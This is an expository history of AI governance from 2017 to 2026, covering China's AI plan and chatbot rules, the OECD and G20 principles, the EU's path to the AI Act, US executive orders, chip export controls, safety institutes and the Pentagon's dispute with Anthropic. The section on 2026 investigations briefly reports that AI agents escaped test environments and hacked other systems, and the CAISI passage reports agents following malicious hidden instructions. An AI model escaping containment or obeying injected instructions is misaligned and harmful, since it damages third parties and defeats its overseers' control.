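Civilian officials had to decide what AI should be allowed to do at home, and most of them began by promoting it. Canada announced the first national AI strategy in March 2017, with C$125 million for research. France promised €1.5 billion in March 2018, and Germany promised €3 billion that November. In 2019 the European Commission, China and the United States endorsed nearly the same AI principles, but they took different approaches to regulation. By the end of 2021 the Commission had drafted a general law on AI, China had started to issue binding rules for particular uses, and the United States had told its agencies to avoid regulating AI needlessly.

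### China's timetable

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan best known for its goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030. The plan also gave dates for making rules, which the White House reports of 2016 had not done. The stages below come from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | Size of the core AI industry | Rules |
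|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | First laws and a wider system of norms; the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and norms |

Officials expected law to help the industry grow. They wanted to start with self-driving cars and service robots, so that a legal basis would be ready when companies deployed them. They also asked for research on civil and criminal liability, and for a way to trace an AI system's actions to somebody responsible. Regulators would hold designers to account and separately supervise how people used the products. They would test how risky, complex and interpretable a system was, though in 2017 researchers had few reliable tests for any of these.

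The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The assessments planned for 2025 could therefore involve checking that a medical program is reliable or that an online service does not threaten public order. The plan warns about unsafe products and also recommends using AI to detect changes in the public's mood and maintain social stability.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The government's plan left companies to choose their own technical methods, so Chinese officials, like American ones, had to supervise people who knew more about the technology than they did.

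In June 2019 a committee of experts appointed by China's science ministry published eight governance principles, with no penalties for violating them. They included fairness, privacy, shared responsibility, and AI that is "secure and controllable", meaning that people can audit it, supervise it and trace its decisions. Under agile governance, the committee also asked for research on the risks of more advanced future AI.

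Binding rules followed within months, but they came from other agencies and dealt with narrower subjects. In November 2019 the internet regulator and two other bodies ordered online services to label audio and video faked with deep learning, starting in January 2020. That met the plan's first deadline for regulations "in some areas". In August 2021 the internet regulator published draft rules for the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. Users could switch the recommendations off, and companies would have to promote "mainstream values". The draft rules would protect consumers and extend the state's existing control over what people see online.

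### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019. According to the OECD, all 36 members, including the United States, signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, unions, universities and campaign groups had done the preparatory work in four meetings.

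The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Developers should keep records of their data and decisions so that others can investigate a failure, and they should manage risks at every stage of a system's life, starting with planning and design. The principle therefore covers a laboratory that has not yet released anything.

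The accountability principle, a single sentence, makes developers and operators accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other principles, according to their roles and the state of the art. If a bank buys a loan program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, both the bank and the software company are accountable, but the principle does not specify who compensates the applicants or who decides which risks were unreasonable.

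An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. Countries that do not intend to follow one usually abstain, so adopting it creates some political pressure to comply. The OECD told its digital policy committee to monitor what governments did and report within five years.

OECD (2024) draws on a database built from surveys that officials in each country filled in twice a year about their own AI policies. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the European Union and the 46 countries that had by then adopted the recommendation. Of those countries, 41 had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few in 2017.

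These figures show that governments were busy, but they show little about safety. More than 200 initiatives were about skills and jobs, such as scholarships for AI students, and few countries had set up ways to evaluate their strategies. Governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures. Several thought that regulation was also needed to deal with the risks of AI. In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

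### What the G20 left out

Through the G20, the OECD's text gained the backing of China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, which were not OECD members. The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached the text to their statement almost unchanged. National leaders welcomed the text in Osaka later that month.

In the annex, G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles for developers and operators but only "takes note of" the five recommendations for governments, which include paying for research on trustworthy AI and reviewing existing regulation. The G20 ministers also described the annex as non-binding, and promised elsewhere in the statement to look for barriers to innovation that they could remove.

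The principles include respect for human rights and "democratic values". China and Saudi Arabia could support that phrase because the annex does not define it and nobody checks whether governments comply. The agreement gave officials in very different countries shared terms, but it didn't show that they wanted the same rules.

### Robots as electronic persons

Europe's route to an AI law began with a European Parliament resolution on robots. It passed on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one, according to the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft one.

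The European Parliament's main concern in its 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, was liability. Under existing law, the victim of a defective product had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which might be impossible if a robot had learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. It also recommended that advanced robots have a "black box" to record the logic behind their decisions.

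One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Companies already have a similar status, as legal persons that can own money and be sued. A care robot could have its own insurance fund, and an injured patient could claim from it without finding out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the nursing home was at fault.

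The danger is that the robot's makers might escape responsibility. If the patient's injuries cost €500,000 and the robot's fund holds €200,000, somebody has to decide who pays the other €300,000. The resolution opposed limiting a victim's compensation just because a machine had done the harm, but it also suggested limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. It stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

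In spring 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots. Euronews (2018) reported that they called the idea "ideological and nonsensical" and blamed it on science fiction and sensational press announcements. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* described the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. By contrast, Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* argued that the Parliament wanted to start a discussion about liability and had not presented electronic personhood as the best solution.

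The wording of the resolution supports Maastricht's reading, but the critics were right that insurance could compensate victims without making the robot a legal person. The Commission left legal personhood for robots out of its April 2018 AI strategy. In October 2020 the Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The resolution's scope was also narrow. It defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so a law based on that definition would have covered a robotic lawnmower but not software that rejects job applicants.

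### Guidelines without red lines

In its 2018 strategy, the Commission put ethics before legislation. That June it appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidelines and then recommend policies. The guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They also included an optional list of questions to help companies check their own systems.

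In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta drew on interviews with members to reconstruct the events behind Thomas Metzinger's complaint that the group had weakened its red lines. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that conceals what it is. Industry members then pressed to remove the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable". The final text presented such uses as concerns to weigh against other considerations.

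Twenty-three of the 52 members came from companies, and lobbyists brought industry's share to 26, or half. Only four members were experts in ethics. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting.

One deletion resulted from a disagreement among academics rather than from industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remained, which recorded that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The European document thus largely left out the long-term concerns that a few American officials had put into their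 2016 research plan.

Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. He wanted binding rules to come next, and he suspected companies were prolonging the ethical debate to delay them. The group's discussions on legislation had stopped in November 2018 because members feared the guidelines would not be ready in time.

### The White Paper of 2020

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options and asks for comments.

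The Commission proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI only. An application would normally count as high-risk if both the sector, such as health care or transport, and the use itself were risky. A program that schedules hospital appointments would probably not count, because its use is not risky. AI used for recruitment, or to identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, would be high-risk in any sector. Companies would have to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before they sold it.

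Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the expert group, assessed the White Paper in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They considered the checks before sale its strongest part. But they thought it was a mistake to single out sectors, because software easily moves from one use to another and a product labelled low-risk could do harm somewhere unexpected. They also objected that the Commission had ignored autonomous weapons and had not waited for the group's final results.

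The Commission received 1,215 responses to its consultation. Of those who answered the question about legislation, 42% wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and only 3% were satisfied with current law. Far more respondents wanted legislation than in the White House's 2016 consultation, though neither group was a random sample.

### How the 2021 proposal classifies a product

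On 21 April 2021 the Commission published its proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act. It dropped the White Paper's list of risky sectors and sorted AI mainly by intended use, much as Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had wanted. There were four tiers:

- **Banned.** A few uses, such as some kinds of harmful manipulation and the scoring of citizens by public authorities.
- **High-risk.** Allowed if the system meets detailed requirements. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to fall into this tier.
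- **Transparency duties.** Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, for instance, and people must label deepfakes.
- **Everything else.** No new obligations, though companies could adopt voluntary codes.

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A lawyer would classify it in this way:

1. The program uses machine learning, so it counts as AI under the proposal.
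2. Ranking candidates is not one of the banned uses.
3. The program is not a safety component of a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, which could have made it high-risk by that route.
4. The proposal has a list of sensitive areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. Software for filtering job applications is on it, so the program is high-risk.

The company must assess the program's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and make the program keep logs. An employer must be able to understand the rankings and overrule them. The company then does its own conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements, and enters the program in a public EU database. It must then monitor the program in use and report serious failures. Violating most of these duties could cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is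 higher.

If the same company sells a chatbot that only tells applicants when the office is open, the company only has to make sure the chatbot is disclosed as a machine. It has no new duties for a filter that removes spam from its inbox.

The Commission estimated that for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, together 5–9% of the system's value. On Dafoe's easy view of AI safety, preventing catastrophes would cost a similar share, 1–10% of development costs, but the Commission's estimate covered only checks on ordinary products.

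The company in this example would still assess its own work. An outside body would have to do so only in some cases, such as certain face recognition systems and products that already needed outside inspection. But national authorities could demand the documents, order a product off the market and impose fines, so this was no longer pure self-governance.

### Models without a stated purpose

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, can rank job candidates, write advertisements or answer medical questions, even if its developer intended none of these uses. The proposal classified a system mainly by its provider's stated purpose, so a general-purpose model often belonged to no tier.

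The duties would fall on whoever gave the model a high-risk purpose. If a firm with ten employees built its recruitment program on GPT-3, the firm would become the provider and have to document the design and the training data, but only OpenAI had most of that information. An explanatory passage in the proposal called for suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate", but no article required them to. The firm would be responsible for OpenAI's choices, and OpenAI would have no direct duty to test the model for dangerous abilities.

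This gap probably exists mainly because the Commission borrowed its method from European product safety law. That method works for lifts and toys, but it depends on a stated purpose, as does the FDA's review of medical software. The OECD's safety principle, by contrast, covered the design stage but was voluntary.

Most of the evidence from the expert group and the consultation predated GPT-3's commercial release, and in March 2021 OpenAI counted only about 300 applications that used it. The expert group had also reduced its discussion of very capable systems to a footnote, so the officials who drafted the law had little advice on them.

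National governments noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed making it explicit by stating that selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. The law the EU adopted in 2024 instead set obligations specifically for such models.

### American guidance against needless rules

Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019. The order provided no new money but directed agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open government data and computing to researchers, train workers and help develop technical standards. It also gave the White House budget office 180 days to write guidance for agencies that might regulate AI.

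The guidance came out on 17 November 2020, after 645 days. Agencies were to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Before writing a rule, they should consider whether existing law, a pilot programme or a voluntary standard would be enough. They should also count the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds, as in the White House report of 2016.

The guidance left agencies free to regulate where the risks justified the cost, and its ten principles included safety, fairness, disclosure and public participation. The main change from the Obama administration's approach was that the burden of proof fell on officials who wanted a new rule. The guidance warned against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard, so these officials had to explain why a weaker measure would not work.

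The budget office also told agencies to publish plans by May 2021 listing their legal powers over AI, any rules they were considering, and the barriers they had found. The plans could have been very useful, because even a government that prefers not to regulate needs to know which agency could act in an emergency.

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examines whether officials carried out the 2019 order, a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers read the three texts line by line, found 45 requirements, and searched for public evidence that each had been carried out. They could confirm fewer than 40%. Of the agencies they expected to publish a plan on their powers over AI, 88% had not done so, and nearly half of the agencies that should have published a list of their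 own AI systems had not.

Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so these figures are a lower limit on compliance. The change of president in January 2021 may also have interrupted the plans. But several of the requirements were to publish a document, and agencies that didn't publish one failed to meet them. The requirements were legal instructions from the president and Congress to the government's own staff, and if agencies struggled to list their powers, they were poorly prepared to use them on companies.

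### Why the three governments diverged

Governments' powers and interests explain the differences between them better than their stated principles. The United States had most of the leading companies, and its officials saw early rules as a threat to that lead. They could also point to existing agencies as regulators, and Congress had failed to pass even a law on self-driving cars.

The European Commission had fewer leading AI companies to protect and a strong reason to legislate. If 27 countries wrote their own AI laws, a company might need 27 versions of its product, and one of the Commission's main jobs is to prevent that. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution had warned that without EU rules, Europe might have to live with standards set by others. China's regulators could issue binding rules without waiting for a legislature. They already controlled online content, so they began with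 rules for that.

### Whether soft law prepared the European law or delayed it

The case that soft law prepared the way rests on how much of it the Commission reused. Its definition of AI in 2021 closely followed the OECD's wording. The guidelines' requirements for human oversight, transparency, robustness and careful use of data became legal requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal also dealt with most of the red lines that the expert group had removed:

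| Red line proposed to the expert group | Treatment in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned for public authorities if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions such as searching for missing children |
| AI that conceals what it is | Allowed only if people learn that they are dealing with a machine, with some exceptions for the police |
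| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the proposal excluded military AI |

By then, the expert group had also moved towards supporting legal rules. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, it recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals and setting rules in proportion to risk.

Evidence also supports Metzinger's suspicion of delay. The Parliament asked for a law in February 2017, and the Commission proposed one 50 months later. For much of that time, companies faced guidelines they could ignore. The interruption in November 2018 shows that work on ethics did displace work on law, at least inside the expert group. But the group delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019, when the Commission had wanted them, so the interruption caused little delay. Any larger delay came from the Commission's decision in 2018 to begin with ethics, and nobody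 can know how soon it would have proposed a law otherwise.

An earlier law might also have been worse. In 2017 the European Parliament was considering physical robots and who would pay for the damage they caused. By 2021 the Commission had proposed a law that covered software for hiring, lending and policing, which was already affecting people. The discussion between those years improved the law for these uses, though people treated unfairly through such software in the meantime had less protection.

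Soft law does not seem to have caused the legislation, since the United States adopted the same OECD principles in the same month as the Europeans and then told its agencies to hold back on regulation. In Europe, von der Leyen had promised a law and had officials who could draft one. Those officials took much of their text from the guidelines. The experts had spent little time on general-purpose AI, and the proposal also gave it little attention, which was its main omission.

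## What governments did, 2022 to 2026, set against the forecasts

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This was the first large intervention after the forecasts of 2019 and 2021, and it came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models widely known. Most government action on the safety of the models themselves came after that release. China had binding rules for chatbots in force by August 2023, and the European Union could enforce its rules for model developers from August 2026. The United States adopted a reporting requirement in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. By December 2026 Congress was considering new laws, and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were looking into safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

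### Chip controls and their reversals

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. No accident preceded the rule. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Officials feared that China would use the chips to design weapons, break codes and monitor its citizens.

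In 2018 the US Commerce Department had struggled to say which AI software mattered. Chips were easier because officials could measure them. The department's 2022 export rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 did 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed an export licence.

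Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later officials stopped using data speed to decide which chips needed a licence, so the A800 needed one too. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20.

The controls also depended on allies, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export rules in 2023. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish being ahead in a technology from getting other countries to accept one's rules for it. For example, Huawei sold good equipment cheaply, yet many countries followed an American ban on it. They argue that the contest between the United States and China will depend largely on which of them other states choose to follow.

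A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited chip sales to most countries and, for the first time, controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply.

Trump's officials tightened the chip controls, then relaxed them. They stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, let them resume that summer, and arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 scores about 15,800 under the 2022 formula, more than three times the original limit. A January 2026 rule let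 officials consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. ABC News notes that the easing followed Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025. Trade talks are a more likely cause than new findings about the chips' capabilities.

The US tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained. A new rule on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the announcement came in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China,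 while his officials disagreed about foreign chip sales. House Democrats were asking whether the department had mishandled a case of diverted chips in Singapore, and on 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

### The American reporting order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training stronger models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senators held hearings the same month. Biden acted on these warnings, although none of them reported a disaster.

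President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the finished model from theft, and hand over the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster that fast can perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, so officials would learn about machines capable of training a reportable model before anyone had started to train one.

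The order gave officials roughly the "insight" into company research that Musk had wanted in 2017, but no power to stop a model's release or set a standard that the model had to meet. The reporting threshold was also high. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the order came out, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the number that triggered a report.

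In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. The Republican Party had promised in its election platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July his administration justified the revocation in its AI Action Plan, saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months and ended because of an election. No official study had found that it failed or cost too much.

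### The British and American institutes

Britain moved first on government testing. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the government hosted a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute could demand access, so both relied on the companies' consent.

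Both institutes later changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. It kept studying whether people might lose control of advanced systems, and in July it launched the Alignment Project.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan assigned it technical work that a safety institute might have done anyway, such as writing guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves and holding meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year. But the plan also assigned it to check Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points and to help collect intelligence on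 foreign AI projects.

The two kinds of work can overlap, as they did in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, so this is a safety problem for anyone who uses one to read email. The evaluation was also an argument for buying American models.

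### China's rules for services open to the public

China was already regulating AI before ChatGPT came out. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which regulators had drafted in August 2021, took effect in March 2022. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, three agencies adopted rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, pictures, sound and video. The agencies were mainly concerned with deepfakes, but the wording was broad enough to cover chatbots.

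ChatGPT did speed up the next step. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. A company whose service can influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Among other concessions, the final version dropped the draft's requirement that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and it did not cover research or products not offered to the Chinese public.

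A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the assessment. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so companies could not pass by refusing everything. Western regulators lacked a measurable standard of this kind, but much of what it measures is obedience to political censorship. Since September 2025 services have also had to label the content their systems generate.

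China's 2017 plan promised the country's first AI laws by 2025, and China came close to meeting that goal. It still had no general AI law, but in October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, on the news site ifeng (2026), the economic planning agency said in November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

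### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not properly cover models with many uses. National governments were already working on this gap in 2022, and ChatGPT made it urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place separate duties on model developers. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their young AI companies. The two sides agreed on binding duties in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

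Every developer of a general-purpose model now has to document it, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. So OpenAI has to supply much of the description that the 2021 text required from small firms building on OpenAI's models.

Heavier duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. GPT-4 is above this threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, although it was well below the American one.

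| | American order of 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for the heavier duties |
| Safety tests | Report the results of any tests | Carry out tests and reduce serious risks |
| Power over a dangerous model | None | The Commission can restrict it or order it off the market |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
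| Position in December 2026 | Revoked | Commission can enforce it |

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Europe took 44 months from ChatGPT's release to reach enforcement, five times as long as China took to put its rules into effect and four times as long as Biden took to sign his order. But because the AI Act is a law, no single election can remove it.

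### Investigations and bills in 2026

Incidents prompted the next round of government action. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The case may depend on whether the incidents count as research or use. The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). The agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had sold that use of them to a customer, so the weakness in Etzioni's exemption for research is now a practical legal question.

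In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios (2026) reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

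The FTC did this under the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which Calo had praised for surviving changes in technology. But it was a sharp turn for the administration. Fifteen months earlier, the Action Plan had ordered a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure none would "unduly burden AI innovation".

Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in what a company would have to do first:

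- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make a company get approval before it releases an advanced model, much as drug companies do.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

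The liability rule resembles Scherer's 2016 proposal, and the limit on speed would give an agency the power Musk asked for in 2017. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. That also departs from the Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send federal money.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms, or to declare the company a risk to the military supply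 chain.

He chose the second, the supply-chain label, which lets the government shut a supplier out of military work. Congress had written such powers largely with foreign companies in mind. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 27 August 2026 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell military contractors to drop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon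 can stop buying Claude*).

Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported that a separate, narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon won that case on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the label, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its options. The September ruling did not overturn Lin's decision, because any appeal against that decision would go to a different court.

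The appeals court relied on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, this may make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public will hear less about the limits companies ask for on military use of AI.

### Which measures were about safety

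One way to sort these measures is by whether a government would still want them if no rival country had an AI industry. The EU's duties for model developers would still make sense, because a dangerous model is dangerous wherever its competitors are, and so would most of Biden's reporting order. The chip controls would serve no purpose, because governments would have no foreign buyers to worry about.

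Some measures serve both safety and national advantage. CAISI's tests for hidden instructions would be useful in any country, unlike its tests for Communist Party talking points. China's registration system protects consumers, but it also protects the government from criticism, which serves neither purpose. The supply-chain label was worded as a security measure, but the dispute was about a supplier's conditions of sale, and the label did not make Claude more reliable, whichever side was right.

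The two kinds of measure also had different causes. Rivalry with China led to the chip controls, which were later relaxed because of bargaining with China. The safety measures of 2023 followed a popular product and warnings from well-known experts, and were not prompted by a disaster. Incidents became a main reason for official action only in 2026, and even then the first regulators to act in the United States and Europe were those that already had the legal power.

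### How the ten levers fared

In March 2021, Fischer and colleagues ranked ten ways the American government might influence AI for national security reasons. The table compares their ratings with what happened by December 2026.

| Lever | Likelihood given in 2021 | Use on AI since then |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | In use; more likely to follow | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $11 billion for chip research, besides $39 billion for factories |
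| Foreign investment restrictions | In use; more likely to follow | Reviews continued. Since January 2025, rules have also limited American investment in Chinese AI |
| Export controls | In use; more likely to follow | Broad chip controls from 2022, with repeated changes |
| Visa vetting | In limited use; more plausible | The 2020 restrictions stayed under Biden. In 2025 the State Department announced tougher vetting of Chinese students |
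| Expanded visas | Major reform unlikely; smaller changes depend on the administration | Biden eased some rules for skilled workers. Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas in 2025 |
| Secrecy orders | Isolated use possible; extensive use highly unlikely | No public evidence of use |
| Prepublication screening | Unlikely without much greater security concerns | No general system |
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely without much greater security concerns | Compulsory reports from 2023 to 2025; a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
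| Antitrust for security reasons | Unlikely | Ordinary competition cases only |
| "Born secret" classification | Very unlikely without much greater security concerns | No such law |

The ranking held up well. The government used the top three levers heavily and clearly used only one of the bottom five. Some of this was easy to predict, since three levers were already in use and governments seldom give up one that works for them. The visa predictions were better tests, and they were also right. Policy changed with the administration, and Congress passed no major reform.

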